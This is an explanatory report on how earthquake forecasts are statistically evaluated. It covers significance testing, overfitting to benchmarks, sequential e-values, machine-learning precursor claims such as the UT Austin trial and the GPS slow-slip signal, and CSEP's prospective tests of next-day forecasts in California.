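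The choice of test changes the Italian results. LM's lead of 0.25 per earthquake over the other ETAS model has a $z$ of 11.4 in the T-test but only 1.56 in the Diebold–Mariano test, which is not significant at the 5% level. Its lead of 0.93 over the third model, which does not use ETAS, remains significant. A $z$ of 1.56 implies a standard error of 0.16, so the 262 earthquakes provided about as much evidence as 35 independent ones. Fifteen years of Italian data could reliably show only a difference of at least 0.45 per earthquake between these two models. Other published comparisons, including *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential*, use the T-test and may also overstate the significance of their results.

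Block resampling is an alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. A program cuts the series of score differences into overlapping blocks of several consecutive weeks, draws blocks at random until it has a series of the original length, and calculates that series' average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the range of uncertainty. Drawing whole blocks keeps neighbouring weeks together, so the resampled series have roughly the same clustering as the real one.

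*S2S-JEPA* (2026), which presents an AI model for forecasts several weeks ahead, resamples its 102 weekly forecasts in eight-week blocks. The blocks allow for dependence within a season but not for differences between years, and the paper warns that its uncertainty ranges are optimistic because the test covers only two years. A short earthquake test has the same problem because aftershock sequences can last for years. Blocks long enough to contain a whole sequence would leave too few to resample.

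### Choosing the best of many models

These calculations assume a single comparison that the researchers chose in advance. If they try 20 independent models with no skill, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. With 50 independent earthquakes and $s=1$, the best of the 20 models will lead the baseline by 0.26 on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 models, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which raises 1.96 in the power formula to 3.02. Detecting a gain of 0.2 then takes 373 independent earthquakes instead of 196. The correction is stricter than necessary when the models resemble each other. It works only if the researchers count every version they tried.

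Comparing just two models can also involve many tests. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, point out that weather studies often test dozens of lead times, variables and places separately, and that some results will be significant by chance. They propose confidence bands wide enough to contain all the true values at once with a stated probability. In one example comparing economic forecasts, allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the ordinary band, and covering all lead times at once widened it considerably more.

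The AI model Pangu-Weather was also compared with ECMWF's ensemble on European temperatures in 2022, at 31 lead times. Pangu-Weather gives single values, so a statistical method was used to turn these into probabilities. Pangu-Weather was significantly better at the 10% level up to about 100 hours ahead, while the ensemble was more accurate beyond 150 hours. Simulations by Pohle and colleagues suggest that even these confidence bands can be too narrow when dependence is strong.

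### Benchmarks that researchers use repeatedly

On a public benchmark, many teams select models using the same test set over several years. Each team sees which ideas scored well and builds on them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that once these scores influence the choice of model, the model and the test set are no longer independent, and the usual error formulas do not directly apply. Keeping the test data secret does not prevent this, because the scores carry information about the data.

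In practice, the damage has often been small. The same paper cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. Kaggle entrants see their scores on one test set, and the final ranking uses another. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language datasets. They chose each model's settings, such as its learning rate, once with a validation set and once with the test set. Tuning on the test set raised scores on every dataset, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how they split the data. The models' ranking barely changed as long as they were all tuned the same way.

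These results are less reassuring for rare events. Fregonara and colleagues explain that tuning is safe when the real differences between versions of a model are larger than the differences due to chance in the sample. Their datasets had about 2,800 to 60,000 examples. With seven earthquakes, the chance differences are usually larger than the real ones.

Another explanation for the small damage has the same limit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal to estimate overfitting from how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who has learned nothing from the test set. A model with a short description cannot have memorised thousands of test cases. But it takes very little information to make a model favour seven earthquakes, perhaps only a single design choice.

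Fregonara and colleagues also warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set. This can easily happen in earthquake forecasting, where a neural network has many settings to try but researchers may fit the ETAS baseline only once. If they choose the network's settings by its test score, the network gets an advantage over ETAS.

### Checking the results as they arrive

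When events arrive one at a time, researchers will want to look at the score before the evaluation ends. An ordinary significance test is valid only if they look once, at a time fixed in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from two equally good forecasters and applied an ordinary t-test after 150, 300, 450 and 600. Stopping at the first significant result raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 12%.

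Their alternative works like a series of bets against the established model. Suppose that this model gives a 1% chance of a large earthquake each week and a new model gives 2%. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it every week. The money is multiplied by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for what happened:

- If there is an earthquake, the factor is $0.02/0.01 = 2$.
- If there is none, the factor is $0.98/0.99 \approx 0.99$.

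If the established model is right, the bet is fair, because the average factor is $0.01\times2+0.99\times(0.98/0.99)=1$. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researchers can therefore check the money every week and reject the established model as soon as it reaches 20 units. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value.

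This still requires data. If the new model is right, the money grows by about 0.4% a week on average, so it takes about 15 years and 15 earthquakes to reach 20. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that e-values generally need more data than an ordinary test with a fixed end. But in their comparison of rain forecasts for four European airports, the two methods led to largely the same conclusions.

Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that the established model is at least as good as the new one in every period. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the new model is better some of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. Given enough data, Henzi and Ziegel's test would reject the hypothesis that the rival is always at least as good, even though the rival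 is clearly better overall.

Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average score difference so far, with a range that is updated as data arrive. There is a 95% probability that the range contains the true average at every point in the test, so researchers can check it as often as they like. They compared probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds for 25,165 baseball games. The range did not show that the odds were better until about the 10,000th game.

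Allowing unlimited looks widens the range. In the simplest version of the method, it extends at least 3.0 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many cases. The method also requires a score with a fixed maximum and minimum, such as the Brier score. The log score lacks these limits, which is inconvenient for earthquake forecasting. Choe and Ramdas suggest either limiting the log score, which makes it improper, or rescaling it. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives a similar test for calibration, based on e-values.

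### Alim's study of Central Asia

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* shows how these problems combine. Its author, Igilik Alim, had reported that a neural network was better than a linear model at forecasting weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia. The 2026 version withdraws or corrects much of that work. The test covers 17 map cells over 144 weeks, or 2,448 cell-weeks.

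The strongest result concerns busy cell-weeks, those with at least three earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. There were six, while the simple ETAS model with Poisson counts predicted 0.72. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Alim used the model to calculate each cell-week's probability of being busy and combined these into a distribution for the total. Under that distribution, a total as extreme as six has a probability of 0.00009.

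Six cases are enough here because the shortfall is so large, a factor of 8.3. But the calculation assumes the cell-weeks are independent given the forecasts. Two of the six fell in the same week, and counting them as one raises the probability to only about 0.002. If the six came from three separate sequences, the probability would be about 0.07, which is no longer significant. The result also depends on setting the threshold at three earthquakes. Eleven cell-weeks had at least two, compared with the 7.6 ETAS expected, and that difference could easily be chance.

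The network's 3.4% lead over the linear model with cell averages is much weaker evidence, because it depended on a single cell-week. Alim also retrained the network from five random starting points (seeds). Five of the six effects in the earlier version's main table changed sign between seeds. The network's expected number of busy cell-weeks ranged from 2.0 to 8.6 across seeds, so a team that trained it only once could have reported that it forecast too few, too many or about the right number.

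The earlier version also claimed a 12.5% better CRPS for weeks with at least five earthquakes. Alim has withdrawn that claim, which was based on six cell-weeks, four of them in one cell.

The earlier version also counted earthquakes down to magnitude 3.0, although the catalogue is complete only from 4.5. With the lower limit, there were 14 busy cell-weeks against an ETAS forecast of 5.1, which was too low by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8.3. Alim concludes that the incomplete data hid most of the effect. That may be right, but the lower limit also more than doubles the number of earthquakes, which makes three in a week less unusual. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the change comes from missing data.

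Alim used the power formula to judge whether the network differs from a version of ETAS that lets the counts vary more widely. ETAS had the better log score by 0.0032 per cell-week, while the smallest difference that 144 weeks of data could detect 80% of the time was 0.0045. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.043, just below the usual 5% limit. These results are compatible because an observed difference is significant at 1.96 standard errors, but the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. Alim is right not to declare a winner on such a narrow margin, especially after so many comparisons. If the true difference is 0.0032, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 285 weeks of data.

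### The blind test on 2024–2026

In September 2026, Alim fixed the code, wrote down the expected results, and only then downloaded the earthquakes from January 2024 to mid-September 2026. All the models used data up to the end of 2023. These steps protect against tuning on the new data, but the earthquakes had already happened and were public knowledge. Alim has not published the written expectations, so readers cannot check them.

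The new period had seven busy cell-weeks. ETAS with Poisson counts predicted 0.39, again far too few. The version with more variable counts predicted 4.2, which is consistent with seven. Alim reports that the test rejected every Poisson model, including the linear one, which predicted too many, at 12.2.

Three of Alim's expectations turned out to be wrong:

| Quantity | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
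| Total earthquakes forecast by ETAS ÷ observed total | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.64 |
| Network's deviance compared with the linear model with cell averages | Within 3% | 48% lower (better) |
| Total from an ETAS version that simulates aftershocks within the week ÷ observed total | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.80 |

All three failures are largely due to one sequence. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake on 22 January 2024 led to 45 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in one cell-week, while the highest count in the training data was 22. The linear model with cell averages extrapolated to forecasts as high as 685 earthquakes in a cell-week. ETAS, by contrast, forecast too few. Alim had fitted it separately to each cell, and this cell had only 30 earthquakes in 14 years of training data. The fitted aftershock rate fell so steeply that ETAS forecast only 0.08 earthquakes for the following week, when eight occurred.

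The network's forecasts never exceeded 2.1 earthquakes in a cell-week, so it did not predict the sequence either. It scored better than the linear model mainly because it avoided a very large false alarm. From May 2024 on, the models' deviances were within about 6% of each other, and ETAS had the lowest. The 48% advantage therefore comes from how two models responded to one large earthquake, and is weak evidence of which would do better after the next one.

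## Claims that machine learning finds warning signs before earthquakes

The neural networks tested against ETAS use past earthquakes to forecast future ones. Some researchers instead look for precursors, changes in or around a fault that would warn of a large earthquake. Nobody has found one that works reliably. Machine learning has revived the search because it can scan years of recordings for patterns too faint or complicated for people to notice.

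### From signal to alarm

Researchers search continuous recordings of signals such as ground vibrations, GPS positions or magnetic pulses for a pattern that is more common before large earthquakes than at other times. To turn the pattern into an alarm, they also have to say how large an earthquake to expect, where, and within what time.

After an earthquake, researchers can easily find a pattern in the data from before it. If they check many combinations of signal, time period and distance from the epicentre, some will look unusual by coincidence, and a machine-learning program can check thousands.

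A pattern is useless as a warning sign if it is just as common when no earthquake follows. One group reported unusual changes in the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, in the week before California's 1999 Hector Mine earthquake. According to *On the reported ionospheric precursor of the 1999 Hector Mine, California earthquake* (2012), longer records showed that the changes were normal variation.

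A pattern that appears before most large earthquakes can still be a poor warning sign if it also appears in quiet periods. Suppose a region has a large earthquake about once in 50 years, and a pattern appears in 80% of the months before one but also in 5% of all other months. Over 50 years, the pattern appears in about 30 months that are not followed by a large earthquake, so the chance that one follows the pattern is 2.6%. A study that looked only at the months before earthquakes would report a success rate of 80%.

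A claimed warning sign may not come from the ground. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* examines a claim that electromagnetic pulses become more frequent before earthquakes. The number of pulses counted depended on detection thresholds with no physical basis, and the number did not rise before a 2010 earthquake at Alum Rock, California. Pulses were most frequent at the hours when people are most active, so they probably came from human activity nearby.

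These problems are hard to rule out when a method is based on very few earthquakes. Boyce (2024) describes a machine-learning method from the University of Alaska Fairbanks that looks for low-level unrest over large areas and could supposedly give days or months of warning. The researchers based it on two past earthquakes, one in Alaska and one in California. A method that detects only half of all large earthquakes would still have a one-in-four chance of detecting both.

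### Laboratory earthquakes and the Kaggle contest

The most accurate predictions so far are of earthquakes in the laboratory. A machine pushes a block sideways between two others, with crushed material in the gaps to imitate the ground-up rock in a fault. The block sticks, slips suddenly and sticks again. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (2017), Rouet-Leduc and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded the sound this makes. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to take a short stretch of the sound and estimate the time until the next slip. It explained 89% of the variation in that time, compared with 30% for a baseline that used only the average interval between slips. Much of the useful information was in a faint sound that researchers had previously taken for noise.

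In 2019, Los Alamos researchers turned the problem into a public contest on Kaggle, and more than 4,500 teams entered. The organisers later reported that the winning teams had compared the inputs in the training data with those in the test data. This is fair in a contest that supplies both, but it would be leakage in real forecasting because nobody has recordings of the coming years.

Finding warning signs is much harder on natural faults than in the laboratory. *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization* (Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues, 2026) notes that the laboratory successes came from simple, smooth and well-understood faults. Natural faults are more complex, instruments record them in less detail, and researchers know little about their roughness or the fluids inside them. A laboratory fault also slips many times in one experiment,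 so a model can learn from many complete cycles, but instruments have not yet recorded one complete cycle at Frazier Mountain on the San Andreas Fault.

The general approach transfers, in that statistical features of a signal can contain information about the state of a fault. But estimating a fault's present state is easier than forecasting its future. *Automatic speech recognition predicts contemporaneous earthquake fault displacement* (2025), also from Los Alamos, is about estimating the present state, as "contemporaneous" in its title indicates.

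### The University of Texas trial in China

UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (2023) describes a test on future earthquakes, which is stronger evidence than a search through old records. Every week for 30 weeks, a system developed by Yangkang Chen and colleagues predicted whether an earthquake would strike in the following week, and if so, where and how large. The system used acoustic and electromagnetic signals recorded by a Chinese network of stations. According to Communications of the ACM, it calculated 95 features from every ten minutes of data, condensed them into a smaller set, and used random forests to predict whether an earthquake would occur and its magnitude.

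The system correctly predicted 14 of 15 earthquakes, or 93%, to within about 200 miles, and gave eight false alarms. UT Austin says that it predicted 70% of earthquakes, but that figure is probably the share of weeks that the system got right. If each week counts once, it gave a correct alarm in 14 weeks and correctly gave none in seven, which makes 21 out of 30. The share of alarms that were right, 14 out of 22 or 64%, is more useful to anyone deciding whether to act on one.

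UT Austin does not report a base rate, but the same counts imply that about half of the weeks had an earthquake of the target size. The table compares the system with two simple rules. It counts the location of every alarm from these rules as correct, which overstates their accuracy.

| Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Quiet weeks without an alarm | Weeks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
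| AI system | 14 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 70% |
| Alarm every week | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 50% |
| 22 alarms in random weeks (average) | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 50% |

The AI system had only three more hits than randomly timed alarms would average. Random timing would produce 14 or more hits about 1.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the system won a contest with 600 teams, according to the Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* (2023). If none of the teams had any skill and all gave alarms equally often, about 11 would have done this well by luck.

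Luck probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the same team had come second in 2021. But a team can do well year after year without detecting any precursor if it knows where earthquakes usually occur in the region and how they cluster. A circle with a radius of 200 miles covers a larger area than Italy. If 80% of the region's earthquakes fall within one such circle, a forecaster who named its centre every week would have had about 12 hits, but also 18 false alarms.

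UT Austin also says that the predicted magnitudes were almost exactly right, which is less impressive than it sounds. By the Gutenberg–Richter law with $b=1$, 68% of earthquakes above any minimum magnitude are within half a unit of it, so someone who always predicts a quarter of a unit above the minimum will be within a quarter of a unit 68% of the time.

Forecasting a 50% chance of an earthquake every week, the base rate in the trial, would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Treating the system's alarms as 100% forecasts and the absence of an alarm as a 0% forecast gives 0.30, which is worse. Using the rates at which earthquakes actually followed, 64% after an alarm and 12.5% after no alarm, improves the score to 0.20. All three rates come from the trial itself, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a modest gain at best.

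Chen's colleague Sergey Fomel said that the team was not close to making predictions for anywhere in the world, but had shown the problem to be "solvable in principle". The trial does not establish this, because it does not show that the signals contained a precursor. Researchers could test for one by comparing the system with an ETAS model fitted to the same region. UT Austin planned a further test in Texas, which has 300 seismic stations and many small earthquakes.

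### The GPS signal before large earthquakes

In 2023, two geophysicists reported in *Science* that large earthquakes seem to begin with about two hours of slow, accelerating slip. This is the most closely examined recent claim of a warning sign, and although it involves no machine learning, it raises the same questions. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) explain the method and respond to its critics.

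They expected any such slip to be too small to detect before a single earthquake, so they combined 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each five-minute step, they calculated

$$S(t)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\vec u_{ij}(t)\cdot\vec g_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

Here $\vec u_{ij}(t)$ is the movement recorded at station $j$ before earthquake $i$, $\vec g_{ij}$ is the movement that slow slip at the earthquake's starting point would cause there, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the station's noise level. The sum rises when many stations move in the expected direction. It rose in the last two hours before the earthquakes.

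To check whether chance could explain this, Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation for 100,000 randomly chosen periods. Their main measure was the average of $S$ over the last 1 hour 50 minutes, divided by its highest earlier average. The ratio was 1.82 before the earthquakes, and only 0.3% of the random periods matched it. Only 0.03% also ended with an unbroken rise as long as the one before the earthquakes.

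Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon reanalysed the data, which Bletery and Nocquet had published with their code. *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023) reports that the signal disappeared when they removed common-mode noise, the errors that GPS stations in a network share. Such errors can make a whole network seem to drift in one direction. If that happens to be the expected direction, $S$ counts the same error at every station.

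Bletery and Nocquet confirmed the result for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate the shared noise. The estimated noise alone also produced a similar rise. Their main defence is that the filter may also remove real slip. When they added an artificial precursor to real noise from the day before, the filter erased it. But with noise from other periods, filtering usually made the artificial precursor clearer. The disappearance of the signal in the observed data is therefore evidence against a real precursor, though not conclusive.

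Their own further tests give mixed results:

- The ratio was highest when they assumed the true locations of the earthquakes, and it fell when they moved them 50 km or more. It was also high only for slip directions close to the true ones. Both results favour real slip.
- When they shuffled the expected movements among the stations for each earthquake, the ratio still had a median of 1.23, so shared noise probably contributes to the signal. In 6.5% of the shuffles, it was at least as high as with the correct movements.
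- Without the three earthquakes that count most in the sum, the signal weakens strongly. By the published weights, the 90 earthquakes provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones at most.

The 6.5% is less impressive than the 0.03%, but it is a better guide to whether the signal comes from the faults, because the shuffled data contain the same noise at the same time. Bletery and Nocquet conclude that shared noise alone is very unlikely to explain the signal, but they leave its origin open. They have withdrawn a separate claim about oscillations before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

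Even a real signal of this kind would not yet allow predictions, because it is visible only after adding up records from many earthquakes whose location and direction of slip are already known. False alarms would also be a problem, even for a better network that could detect the pattern before a single earthquake. With a false-positive rate of 0.03% and a check every two hours, it would give about 130 false alarms per century on a fault that might rupture once in that time.

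### Patterns in small earthquakes

Karimpouli and colleagues, whose study GFZ led, look for warning signs in earthquake catalogues. They link each earthquake $j$ to the earlier earthquake $i$ for which this measure is smallest:

$$\eta_{ij}=t_{ij}\,(r_{ij})^{d}\,10^{-bM_i}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$ are the time and distance between the two earthquakes, $M_i$ is the magnitude of the earlier one, and $d$ describes how earthquakes are spread over the map. Earthquakes connected by small enough values form a family. The team calculates about 100 features of each family, such as its number of earthquakes and how tightly they cluster. The K-means algorithm then groups families with similar features into a few categories, which the team ranks from stable to "critical".

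| Earthquake | Magnitude | When the most critical category mainly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, 2023 | 7.8 | The last eight months |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 | 6.1 | The last three months |
| Iquique, Chile, 2014 | 8.1 | The last two weeks |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 | 6.2 | No critical category |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 | 7.5 | After a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, but not just before the mainshock |

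The researchers claim that their method identifies preparatory phases "when present" and has potential for operational forecasting. The first claim is hard to refute, because if the method finds nothing before an earthquake, as at Amatrice, they can conclude that the catalogue contained no preparatory phase. A forecaster would have to count this as a miss. Earlier studies had also already found unusual activity in the three cases where the method succeeded.

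The study doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because all five catalogues end with a large earthquake. False alarms seem likely, though, because small families of the most critical category appeared years before the mainshocks, near Kahramanmaraş in 2018 and near L'Aquila in 2006–2007.

The team also simulated real-time use. For Kahramanmaraş, they fitted the categories to data from 2017–2019, then moved forward in time and checked whether new families needed an additional category. The need rose clearly from mid-2022, about eight months before the earthquake. It also rose about a month before L'Aquila and two weeks before Iquique, but not before the other two earthquakes. The simulation removes some of the hindsight, but the researchers had designed the method around these earthquakes. The method also relies on an expert to judge how critical a new category is, and an expert who knows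 what happened next can't judge it blind.

This study also lacks a comparison with ETAS. Many of the critical features, such as more earthquakes and tighter clustering, would raise an ETAS forecast too. At Iquique, a magnitude 6.7 foreshock struck about two weeks before the mainshock, so ETAS would also have forecast a higher risk for those two weeks. The families are useful for forecasting only if they improve on the ETAS forecast. Karimpouli and colleagues acknowledge that they had few families, only 96 for Kahramanmaraş, and that the method needs some adjustment for each case.

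### Slow slip at Parkfield

The other 2026 study led by GFZ, *Slow slip modulates low-frequency seismicity on the Parkfield segment*, makes a narrower claim and supports it better. Zali, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues searched for slow slip in 2009–2016 recordings from borehole strainmeters, which measure tiny deformations of the rock. A neural network condensed each day's recording into 24 numbers, and K-means grouped similar days.

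The team could check the result against a list of 71 slow-slip events that someone had already found by eye in the same recordings. The program found 90% of these and 21 new ones, 14 of which also appeared on instruments that measure surface movement. It also made 16 false detections, mostly in 2016 and probably due to instrument noise, and picked up three other signals that the team rejected. Before human review, about 18% of its detections were therefore wrong.

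The slow-slip events lasted 25 to 100 minutes. Low-frequency earthquakes, weak tremors deep on the fault, were more frequent on the day of a slow-slip event and the two days after it. The team compared these days with randomly chosen periods without slow slip, a check that many precursor studies omit. But they focused on low-frequency earthquakes shallower than 20 km after finding a stronger correlation there, so the size of the effect needs confirmation on new data. They found at most a weak link between slow slip and ordinary earthquakes.

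GFZ's *San Andreas Fault* says that slow slip can influence later seismic activity, but does not claim to predict large earthquakes. Phelan goes further and suggests that the work brings seismologists closer to the "true early warning signs" of major earthquakes. The data can't show this because the recordings contain no large local earthquake that slow slip could have preceded; Parkfield's last magnitude 6 earthquake was in 2004.

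### Turning a pattern into a tested forecast

A pattern found in old data becomes testable once researchers fix every choice in advance, including the thresholds, the area, the time window and the magnitude range. A program has to issue the alarms without an expert's judgement. The researchers should then run it on all available records, including places and years without a large earthquake, to see how often it gives an alarm.

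The next step is to combine the alarms with ETAS. Suppose ETAS expects a share $\tau$ of earthquakes to occur during alarms, while the actual share is $\nu$. These are the quantities behind a Molchan diagram, except that $\nu$ counts the earthquakes caught instead of those missed. The best adjustment multiplies the ETAS rate by $\nu/\tau$ during alarms and by $(1-\nu)/(1-\tau)$ at other times. The expected information gain per earthquake is then

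$$IG=\nu\ln\frac{\nu}{\tau}+(1-\nu)\ln\frac{1-\nu}{1-\tau}$$

If ETAS predicts that 10% of earthquakes will occur during alarms and 50% do, the forecast rate is five times the ETAS rate during alarms and 0.56 times the ETAS rate at other times. The gain is 0.51 per earthquake. If the alarms only reflect clustering that ETAS already describes, $\nu$ equals $\tau$ and the gain is zero.

Such a strong precursor could be confirmed quickly. If it works, there is an 83% chance that at least four of ten independent earthquakes would occur during alarms, compared with 1.3% if ETAS is right. Waiting for ten large earthquakes on one fault would take centuries, but a precursor that is supposed to work in general can be tested across many regions at once.

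Much of this is already possible for the GPS signal. In 2024, Bletery and Nocquet added 19 earthquakes to the original 90, and the main ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1. They present this as support, but the new total still includes the earthquakes that suggested the pattern. The 19 new earthquakes carry about 37% of the weight, so scoring them alone, with the time window and the ratio fixed as in 2023, would be more informative. Future earthquakes could then be added to that separate total.

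## Tests on events that have not yet happened

A model may do well on old data because its designers already knew what had happened. Careful researchers can limit this hindsight, but only testing on future events removes it entirely, because nobody can design a model around an earthquake that has not happened.

### What each kind of test rules out

A retrospective test uses past events. In its weakest form, the model may have learned from data recorded after the events it is scored on. A pseudo-prospective test also uses past events, but the researchers go through them in order and fit the model only to events earlier than the ones it is scored on. Brehmer and colleagues define a prospective test as one that uses only data gathered after the developers submitted the model. The table shows which sources of a false gain each test does not rule out.

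| Source of a false gain | Retrospective | Pseudo-prospective | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model to later events | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Using input data that someone corrected later | Possible | Possible, unless the test uses saved copies | Ruled out |
| Designing the model around known events | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Reporting only the best of many versions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out if the testers report every model |
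| Choosing the score after seeing the results | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless the rules fix the score |
| A weak baseline | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Luck with few events | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The third row is the main weakness of pseudo-prospective tests, and even Alim's blind test in Central Asia did not fully avoid it.

*Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) states that prospective testing effectively eliminates concerns about overfitting. A developer can still submit an overfitted model, but overfitting to past events will not improve its score on future ones.

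### From RELM to CSEP

Organised prospective testing of earthquake models in California began with the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group, formed in 2001. Its members submitted competing models instead of agreeing on one. The first test covered the five years from 2006, and the models could use only earlier data. The most informative model was HKJ, which forecasts fixed earthquake rates from a smoothed map of past earthquakes.

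Researchers later multiplied HKJ by other RELM models to make hybrids, some of which clearly beat HKJ on past earthquakes. In *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* (2022), Bayona and colleagues tested 16 hybrids on 40 earthquakes from the following decade, and none was significantly more informative than HKJ. They attribute this mainly to two clusters, the 2016 Hawthorne and 2019 Ridgecrest sequences, to which every model had assigned an extremely low probability. Forty clustered earthquakes are too few to rule out a small advantage for the hybrids.

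RELM grew into CSEP, which runs such tests around the world. For daily forecasts in California, CSEP asked research groups to submit programs, not forecasts. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe the procedure:

1. Staff at a testing centre in California installed each program and checked that it reproduced the developers' own results. They then ran it on a trial machine for weeks or months.
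2. Another machine ran the approved programs every day without the developers' involvement. Each forecast covered 24 hours from midnight UTC and could use only earthquakes from before that midnight.
3. All the programs received the same earthquake catalogue as input, and their parameters never changed.
4. Most forecasts gave an expected number of earthquakes for each of 391,782 bins. These came from 7,682 map cells, each 0.1 degrees wide, and 51 magnitude ranges.
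5. Researchers compared the forecasts with the earthquakes that the catalogue later recorded at depths of up to 30 km.

### Eleven years of forecasts for California

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, August 2026) reports the main results. From August 2007 to August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. Twenty-one of the models forecast earthquakes of that size, and the other six forecast only those of magnitude 4.95 or more. The table shows how many of the 21 passed each test.

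| What the test compares | Method | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of earthquakes | Poisson distribution | 2 of 21 |
| Total number of earthquakes | Negative binomial distribution | 20 of 21 |
| Locations | Simulated maps for each active day | 15 of 21 |
| Magnitudes | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 20 of 21 |

The two number tests use the same forecasts and earthquakes. One ETAS version forecast 678 earthquakes, and 579 occurred. With a Poisson distribution, the 95% range around 678 is about 627 to 729, so the model fails that test. The Poisson range is too narrow because the distribution doesn't account for earthquake clustering. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter that widens the range, and Bayona and colleagues estimated it from how much earthquake counts had varied between past periods of the same length.

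The wider range is more realistic, but it makes the test easier to pass. One model forecast at least 44% too many earthquakes and still passed. The width is also uncertain, since a century of records contains only nine 11-year periods. About a quarter of the models matched the number of events in the study's preprint, compared with 95% in the published abstract, though both were based on 597 earthquakes. A prospective test keeps hindsight out of the forecasts, but researchers can still choose how to judge them after seeing the results.

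The location test asks which map cells had at least one earthquake on a given day. If a model expects $\lambda_i$ earthquakes in cell $i$, it gives the cell a probability of $1-e^{-\lambda_i}$ of being active. The score for the day is

$$\sum_i \left[c_i\ln\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i}\right)-(1-c_i)\lambda_i\right]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for an active cell and 0 for any other. Bayona and colleagues first scaled each forecast to the observed number of active cells, so that only the locations mattered. They then simulated 10,000 maps from the forecast and calculated the share that scored worse than the real one. If the model is right, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days. Too many low values mean that the model concentrates the risk in too few places, or in the wrong ones. Too many high values mean that it spreads the risk too widely.

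Both faults appeared after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. The oldest ETAS version had a share of 0.99 in the first week because its forecast was too smooth. STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability) applies the USGS's aftershock formula to each sequence and adjusts it as aftershocks occur. It had a share of 0.00 because it put nearly all the risk in a few cells.

The magnitude result is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests. With $b=1$, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more should include, on average, only 0.6 of magnitude 6.95 or more. The test therefore confirms that the models have the right proportions of small and moderate earthquakes, but provides little evidence about the large ones. The only model that failed was STEPJAVA, a later version of STEP, which forecast more earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7 than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts.

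Bayona and colleagues also compared the forecasts with daily earthquake counts. Every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when the four largest sequences or swarms began. This is unsurprising, because the forecasts were updated only at midnight. In the two weeks after most of the major earthquakes, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts. But most days have no earthquake of this size, and a forecast that never changed would also be consistent with the counts on those days.

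### Which models were better

A vague forecast can pass these tests without being informative, because it can be consistent with almost any outcome. Bayona and colleagues therefore also measured each model's information gain over HKJ. They calculated it per active cell rather than per earthquake to reduce the influence of clusters, and scaled the forecasts to the same total so that the gain mainly reflects how well each model placed the risk each day.

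| Period | Earthquakes | Active cells | Most informative model | Gain over HKJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 – January 2009 | 69 | 47 | STEP | 1.25 |
| January 2009 – September 2010 | 214 | 89 | STEP and the oldest ETAS version | 5.85 |
| September 2010 – July 2012 | 72 | 49 | STEPJAVA | 2.12 |
| July – October 2012 | 27 | 15 | STEP | 0.81 |
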